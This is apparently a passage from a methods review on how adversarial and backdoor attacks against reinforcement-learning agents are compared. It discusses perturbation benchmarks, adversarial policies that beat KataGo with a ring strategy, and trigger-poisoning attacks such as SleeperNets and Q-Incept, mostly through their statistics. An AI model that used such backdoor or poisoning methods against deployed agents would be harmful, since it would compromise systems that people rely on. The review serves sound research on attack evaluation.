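RoAd-RL, the library whose attacks on LunarLander changed rank from one victim to the next, offers a less demanding kind of comparison. Its benchmark covers 192 configurations: six trained agents, four attack conditions (three attacks and none) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and none). Mohan and colleagues ran 600 episodes for each configuration, or 115,200 in total. Their main table reports 126 of the 192 results, omitting the 48 configurations without an attack and the 18 that combine an attack with a defence that rescales and clips observations.

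Giving each configuration a single score, the relative area under its curve of return against ε, is convenient, but different curves can have nearly the same area. The benchmark tests ε at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Suppose attack A reduces the return to 75% at every ε above 0, while attack B has no effect up to 0.025 and reduces the return to 0 at 0.05. If straight lines join the points, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.75, yet an attacker limited to 0.01 should use A and one allowed 0.05 should use B. The score also depends on the largest ε tested. If that were 0.025, B would score 1, the same as no attack.

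The library's use of different norms for different agents also matters more in tasks with larger observations. LunarLander's observation has 8 numbers, so an attacker on the DQN agent can change each by 0.05, giving a perturbation with an overall length of 0.14, almost three times the length allowed against the SAC agent. The motorway task's observation has 25 numbers, so the perturbation allowed against the DQN agent can be five times as long as the one allowed against the SAC agent. The undefended SAC agent scored at least 1.002 on the motorway under every attack, but researchers should test it with ε multiplied by 5 before calling it robust.

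All three attacks in the benchmark use the policy's gradients and try to change only the agent's next action. The benchmark has no learned attackers, no attackers that choose when to attack, and no black-box attackers, which lack access to the policy. Mohan and colleagues list black-box attacks as future work. A score near 1 therefore means only that the agent withstood these three attacks at the sizes tested.

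The defences also had an easy test, because the attacks didn't take them into account. In the library's design, an attack receives the observation and the policy but no information about the defence, which processes the attack's output afterwards. Averaging the last three observations improved the SAC agent's score on LunarLander from 0.590 to 0.752 under the ten-step attack, but an attacker who expected the averaging could push three observations in a row in the same direction. The benchmark showed that several defences fail, but researchers would need to test a defence against attackers who anticipate it to show that it works.

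### Opponents that attack by playing

Some attackers do not alter the victim's observations directly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained attackers against fixed victims in simulated two-player robot games, such as sumo wrestling and blocking a runner. Each attacker controlled only its own body and learned by playing, without access to the victim's weights. The attackers often won by moving in strange ways that disrupted the victim's behavior, and in one game they did so while lying on the ground. They trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victims.

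These attacks have no ε, so the fairest comparison is with an ordinary opponent in the same game. If a normally trained opponent already beats the victim half the time, an attacker's win rate of 60% is unimpressive. Gleave and colleagues included such opponents, and also ran a control in which the victim couldn't see its opponent's position. The blinded victims resisted the attackers much better, which is strong evidence that the attackers won because of what the victim saw rather than because they wrestled better.

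The best-known attack of this kind is on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues report that their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into misjudging a large group of stones that forms a ring.

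That win rate depends on how much KataGo searches. Before each move, the program can examine possible continuations, up to a set number of positions. Without search, it chooses a move from the network's initial output alone. More search made the attack less successful, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. An attack that wins 90% of games against a program without search may be much weaker than one that wins 72% against KataGo at this setting. Attackers can search too, so a comparison has to include the amount of search on both sides.

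The rules are also part of the victim's settings. An earlier attack by the same team tricked KataGo into passing too soon under a computer scoring rule that counts stones most human players would consider dead. Critics objected that this exploited the scoring and showed little about how well the program played. The researchers then added a simple safeguard against early passing and found the ring attack, which beat the protected program. A table that listed both attacks under "KataGo" without mentioning the safeguard would hide the fact that they had different victims.

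The attack also required substantial access and training. The attacker could run KataGo's network on positions of its choice while planning its own moves, and it practised against weaker versions of the program before facing stronger ones. Training took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, which is modest compared with building a superhuman program but far more than most people have access to. Human players have since learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help, so a paper should report both the resources needed to discover an attack and those needed to repeat it.

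Tests of later defences show that results depend on whether the attacker was trained before or after the defence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attackers found other versions of the same ring strategy.

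An old attacker's win rate against a new defence measures only whether the old attack still works. Suppose attack A wins 5% of games against a defended program and attack B wins 80%, but only B has trained against the defence. The gap may come entirely from that training. To compare the methods, researchers would have to retrain both against the same version of the program, with the same rules, search effort, access and computing budget. They would also have to choose the final attackers using one set of games and measure the win rates on another.

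## How much of a reported improvement comes from tuning and chance?

Even when two attacks have the same access, budget and definition of success, one may score higher because its training runs happened to go well or because the researchers tried more settings for it. The published averages and standard deviations are often enough to estimate how much of the lead could have come from chance or from tuning.

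### Layers of randomness

Two agents trained with the same code and settings but different seeds start with different network weights, see different episodes, and can end up with very different policies. If part of the attack is learned, training the attacker adds more randomness. Q-Incept's Q-network learns while the victim trains, so a new seed changes both, whereas researchers testing SA-RL can train several attackers against one victim. Even after training, an agent faces different situations from one episode to the next.

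Suppose researchers train V victims, train A attackers against each, and test every pair for E episodes. If the three layers vary independently, the variance of the average score (its standard deviation squared) is

σ²(victims) / V + σ²(attackers) / (V × A) + σ²(episodes) / (V × A × E)

Testing each agent for more episodes reduces only the error that comes from variation between episodes. Suppose a backdoor attack's success has a standard deviation of 30 points between training runs and 20 points between episodes. If five agents are tested for 100 episodes each, their average success has a standard error of 13.4 points, which is roughly how far that average will typically be from the true one. Testing each agent for 10,000 episodes leaves the error at 13.4 points. Training 20 agents and testing each for 25 episodes cuts it to 6.8 points, with the same total of 500 episodes as in the first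 case.

Rathbun and colleagues averaged their results over 100 episodes and five seeds for Q-Incept and Daze, and over three seeds for SleeperNets. The number of trained agents, one per seed, therefore limits the accuracy of these results far more than the number of episodes does.

Results can also depend on when training stops. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the typical DQN agent's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, depending on the variant and the task. Averaging several late checkpoints reduces this noise, but researchers have to do it for every method they compare.

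### Averages that describe no agent

On a Bitcoin trading task, one version of SleeperNets had an average success rate of 66.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 57.7 points. Two agents that always obey the trigger and one that never does would give exactly these figures, so no single agent had a success rate near 67%.

The calculation that split TrojDRL-W's average on Car Racing into two successes and one failure also works for other results based on three scores:

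| Attack | Average and standard deviation | Individual scores that fit |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL-W, c = 10 | 73.0% ± 46.7 | Two near 100%, one near 19% |
| SleeperNets, α = 0.5, c = 10 | 73.7% ± 45.6 | Two near 100%, one near 21% |
| BadRL-M, c = 5 | 44.1% ± 47.0 | One above 90%, two below 40% |

TrojDRL-W leads BadRL-M by 29 points here, but that lead comes from two successful agents against one. The six runs produced three successes, which can't be split evenly, so one attack had to have more than the other.

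In the Q-Incept paper's results for Safety Car at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Q-Incept scored 100% and SleeperNets scored 87.0% ± 29.1 over five seeds. The SleeperNets figures are possible only if four agents scored about 100% and one scored about 35%, so the entire 13-point lead comes from that one low-scoring agent.

When an attack either works or fails, counting the agents on which it worked is more informative than averaging. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* includes Wilson intervals, which estimate the chance that a newly trained agent will succeed. If all 50 of 50 agents succeed, the 95% interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. The same formula gives much wider intervals for the numbers of seeds in backdoor papers:

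| Successful agents | 95% interval for a new agent |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% |
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |

An attack could therefore score perfectly on three agents and still fail on half of all new ones. The evidence for SleeperNets is stronger because its main results cover 18 agents in six tasks, with about 100% success on each. If the chance of success were the same in every task, the interval for its success rate would be 82% to 100%.

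Published standard deviations also contain errors that individual scores would have exposed. Success rates can't be negative, so the standard deviation of n scores can't exceed their average times √n. One table in the SleeperNets paper gives 17.3% ± 51.5 for TrojDRL-W on Highway Merge, but the limit for three seeds is 30. Another of its tables gives 30.6% ± 24.0 for what appears to be the same setting.

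The Daze paper has a similar problem with Waiter, a simulated task in which a robot carries a ball to a table. Rathbun and colleagues report 74.5% ± 49.4 for the adapted SleeperNets over five seeds, but five scores with that average can't have a standard deviation above 43.3. The figures fit four agents, three near 99% and one near 0%. Daze would probably still rank first at 93.2%, but readers have to guess how many runs the figures cover. Printing the three to five scores behind each result would make this clear and take little space.

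### An 11-point lead on Pacman

Rathbun and colleagues write that Q-Incept outperforms SleeperNets and TrojDRL in all seven of their environments. On Pacman at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Q-Incept averaged 60.1% with a standard deviation of 46.1, and TrojDRL averaged 48.9% with a standard deviation of 30.3. Each average covers five seeds, so the standard error of the difference is

√(46.1² / 5 + 30.3² / 5) ≈ 25

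Q-Incept leads TrojDRL by 11 points, less than half the standard error of the difference. A 95% interval that allows for the small number of runs extends from about 47 points in TrojDRL's favor to about 70 points in Q-Incept's. This experiment therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger at that poisoning rate.

At a rate of 0.3%, Q-Incept scored 100% ± 0 and TrojDRL 13.5% ± 4.5. The difference is 86.5 points, with a standard error of 2, so five seeds are more than enough to show that Q-Incept is better at this rate. The comparison at 0.1% is undecided.

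Differences in normal return need the same check. On Frogger, agents poisoned with Daze averaged about 99 points more than unpoisoned ones, but the standard error of that difference is 56, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Daze's average return is only 3 points higher than SleeperNets' on Frogger, and on Breakout it is lower than both SleeperNets' and TrojDRL's. Rathbun and colleagues nevertheless write that Daze greatly outperforms all earlier methods in average return.

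### How many agents are enough?

Reinforcement-learning researchers have known about this problem for years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training models with reinforcement learning, includes the standard calculation for how many seeds a comparison needs. If scores vary between seeds by σ and the true difference is Δ, then for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each method needs about

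n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. In the worked examples, which are consistent with a standard deviation of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

The two Pacman attacks vary by about 39 points on average, so confirming an 11-point difference would take around 190 seeds per attack. At the speed Rathbun and colleagues measured for Q*bert, the Q-Incept runs alone would take about four months on their desktop computer. It would be more sensible to call the result undecided and use the time to test poisoning rates where the attacks may differ more.

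Papers often report a standard deviation where readers need an interval for the average. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the two. The standard deviation σ describes how much individual runs vary, while the 95% interval describes the uncertainty in their average. For n runs, that interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 × σ / √n. With few runs, 1.96 is too small, and the multiplier should be 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three.

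For TrojDRL-W's 57.2% ± 29.0 on Highway Merge, the approximate formula gives an interval of 24% to 90%, but the correct multiplier for three runs gives −15% to 129%. The second interval includes impossible success rates, which suggests that three runs are too few for this method. SleeperNets' 100% ± 0 gives an interval of zero width, which implies complete certainty after three runs.

Tests for *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, give an idea of how quickly precision improves with more seeds. The team trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average. It narrowed to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, and only slightly after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20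 seeds because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

Five seeds may therefore be a reasonable minimum when all runs behave alike, but not when an attack sometimes fails completely. The choice of average also matters. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) follows the advice of Agarwal and colleagues (2021) to report robust averages with a measure of uncertainty. The interquartile mean, one such average, keeps one strange run from dominating a comparison, but it can also hide a robot's falls or a backdoor attack's complete failure on one agent in five.

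### Six settings against two

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues generally tried their own attack at six settings per task, combining two values of c with three values of α. TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M have no α, so each got two settings. The main table shows the best result for each attack.

Suppose the settings made no difference and every attack's results varied only by chance, following the same normal distribution. On average, the best of two results would be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six would be 1.27 above it. SleeperNets would then lead by about 0.7 standard deviations without being any better.

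The relevant standard deviation is that of an average over three agents. On Highway Merge, the standard deviation of TrojDRL-W's success between agents was 29 points, so for averages of three it would be about 17. If SleeperNets had varied as much, its extra settings would have added about 12 points by chance, compared with its actual lead of 43 points.

In most tasks, SleeperNets' scores hardly varied across settings. It scored 100% at all six settings on Breakout and Safety Car, and at least 99.9% at five of the six on both Q*bert and the Bitcoin task. Picking the luckiest of six results can't produce scores this consistent. On Car Racing, only the two settings with α = 1 worked reliably, which looks more like an effect of α than luck.

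TrojDRL and BadRL also benefited from some tuning that isn't included in the count of two. Rathbun and colleagues chose the lower value of c as the smallest at which these two attacks had some success, and the higher value as the largest that didn't seriously reduce the agents' normal return. They chose poisoning budgets in a similar way. They then tested SleeperNets in these ranges, which they had picked mainly to suit the other two attacks.

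This procedure failed on Car Racing, where the higher value of c was supposed to do no serious damage but ruined the normal return of TrojDRL-W's agents. The same range was also used for two different attacks. Trying six values of c for TrojDRL-W would have been a simple way to equalise the number of attempts.

Highway Merge is an exception to the count of six against two. There, the six SleeperNets settings used c = 5 and c = 10, while its rivals used 30 and 40. The best of the six scored 99.3%, so the headline 100% must come from another experiment, probably one of the later tests with larger c. With those tests included, Rathbun and colleagues published results for ten settings of SleeperNets and five of TrojDRL-W at the same poisoning budget.

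The Q-Incept paper has a different imbalance, because Rathbun and colleagues adjusted Q-Incept to the task but kept TrojDRL and SleeperNets at one setting each in all seven tasks. They updated Q-Incept's Q-network every 50 steps on the Atari games but every 2 steps on Highway Merge, where the attacker had little time to learn, and they also varied when poisoning began. They don't say how many combinations of settings they tried.

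Luck in choosing among settings couldn't explain Q-Incept's leads of more than 85 points on Frogger, Pacman and CAGE-2. But tuning can also improve an attack's true performance, and only one side was tuned in each task.

### How much tuning can change a ranking

Omi and colleagues measured the effects of tuning and chance by training over 160,000 policies with ten algorithms that learn from stored data, across 114 datasets. The study involved no attacks, but the problem of comparing methods is the same. Scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

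A researcher who runs 20 seeds at one poor setting will get a precise estimate of how an algorithm performs at that setting, but not of how it performs when tuned. Tuning can also change how algorithms rank. On 49 datasets, IQL ranked below BCQ with the published settings but above it after tuning. In the *CRAX* tests, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 on one task. Changing one training setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth method.

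Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 tuning attempts as a practical compromise, but in continuous control they found that a search often reached good scores well before the ranking became stable. Giving each attack the same number of attempts may also cover their settings unequally. Six attempts can cover c quite well for TrojDRL, but allow only two or three values each of c and α for SleeperNets.

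Researchers should also measure the chosen setting on new seeds, for the same reason that a robust agent picked from several needs testing against fresh attackers. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used separate seeds for tuning and final evaluation, with 200 attempts in each tuning run. Backdoor researchers could do the same without extra computation. With a budget of 30 runs per attack, for example, they could try 20 settings once each and then train ten new agents at the best one.

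### What an average over tasks rewards

All three attacks in the SleeperNets paper nearly always succeed on Breakout, so the game can't separate them, while Highway Merge separates them clearly. The average therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the researchers include:

| Tasks in the average | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout and Q*bert | 100% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
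| All six | 100% | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

Attack success can't exceed 100%, so a better attack's average lead comes entirely from tasks where its rivals fail. Adding five more easy games like Breakout would make SleeperNets and TrojDRL-W look nearly equal, while adding five versions of Highway Merge would make SleeperNets look far superior. We could infer little about a typical task from either average, because nobody has defined what a typical task is.

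Rathbun and colleagues first ran Breakout and Q*bert to check earlier results, found both games very easy to poison, and concentrated on four other tasks. A year later they included Highway Merge in the Q-Incept tests because it had seemed the hardest. Choosing tasks where older attacks fail gives a new attack more room to improve on them, but a task where every attack succeeds is a poor test. Here the choice didn't favor Q-Incept, which did worst on Highway Merge.

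The choice of tasks can still decide second place. With bounded rewards and the higher poisoning rate in each task, SleeperNets averaged 36.5% over the seven tasks and TrojDRL 28.7%. Without Q*bert and Safety Car, TrojDRL would lead SleeperNets by 24.8% to 22.6%. No selection of tasks could remove Q-Incept from first place, because it scored at least as high as both rivals in every task, which is much better evidence than a high average.

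Omi and colleagues tested how often the choice of tasks changes which algorithm wins. They drew random groups from 57 continuous-control datasets and compared each group's winner with the winner across all 57. The winner was different in 24.7% of groups of ten and 15.5% of groups of 20. They also searched 8,000 such groups and found, for each of three algorithms, a group of only 10 or 12 datasets in which it came first. Backdoor papers usually have fewer than ten tasks, but their attacks often differ by much more than the leading algorithms in this study, so their winners should be more stable.

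### Testing on the same victims

Researchers who attack already trained agents can run every attack on the same agents and compare the results victim by victim. Suppose that under each of two attacks, returns have a standard deviation of 30 points across victims, mainly because some victims are more robust than others, and that the two sets of returns have a correlation of 0.9. If each attack is run on different victims, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 42 points. If both are run on the same victim, it falls to 13, so ten shared victims are as informative as 100 separate ones per attack.

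Each backdoor attack produces its own victim, so these attacks can't be compared on the same finished victim, but they can share seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* used the same 50 seeds for every variant and reported the average of the 50 per-seed differences. The benefit may be small for backdoors, since two agents with the same seed can become very different after the first poisoned update. But sharing seeds takes no extra work, and readers could see from the published scores how much it helped.

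A paired test still has to treat each agent, rather than each episode, as one independent result. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, uses five seeds per task and up to 50 episodes per seed. Its test pairs the two methods' results by seed and episode number, then checks how often randomly swapping the methods within pairs would produce a difference as large as the one observed. If the test swaps each episode separately, as the description suggests, it treats five agents per method as up to 250 independent results.

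Swapping whole agents avoids this, but five pairs have only 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. Even if one attack wins on all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Six pairs can reach 3.1%, so researchers need at least six seeds to use this test.

### Reproducing the baseline first

When an old attack does badly in a new experiment, the new conditions may be too hard for it, or the researchers may have reimplemented it incorrectly. Omi and colleagues faced this question with CQL, which ranked last among their methods for continuous control. They adapted the original code to load their datasets and followed the original tuning advice where it existed. The results were similar, so a simple mistake in their own version was unlikely to explain the poor ranking.

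The researchers could also have reproduced a published CQL score on its original data before changing anything. To test an attack the same way, researchers would first reproduce its published result with the original task, trigger, learning algorithm and measure of success, then change one of these at a time. If the score drops after the trigger changes, for example, they know to look at the trigger for the cause.

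Rathbun and colleagues did part of this for SleeperNets by including Breakout and Q*bert to validate the earlier attacks. TrojDRL-W scored 98.5% and 88.2% on those games with rewards of +1 and −1, which suggests that the rebuilt attack worked. But they trained its victims with the PPO learning algorithm, while Kiourti and colleagues had used A3C. BadRL-M lacked the tuned trigger, so its 47.2% on Q*bert can't confirm or contradict the original BadRL result.

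The adapted SleeperNets in the Daze paper would benefit most from such a check. As printed, the adapted formula gives a larger reward the further an action is from the target, which would train agents to avoid the target action. The error is probably only in the text, because the same attack reached 99.8% on the intersection task. Running the adapted code on Q*bert, where every action either matches the target or doesn't, should reproduce the original 100%. If it did, a basic coding error would be unlikely to explain the 0% on the simulated robot arm, and researchers could focus on how the attack handles continuous actions.
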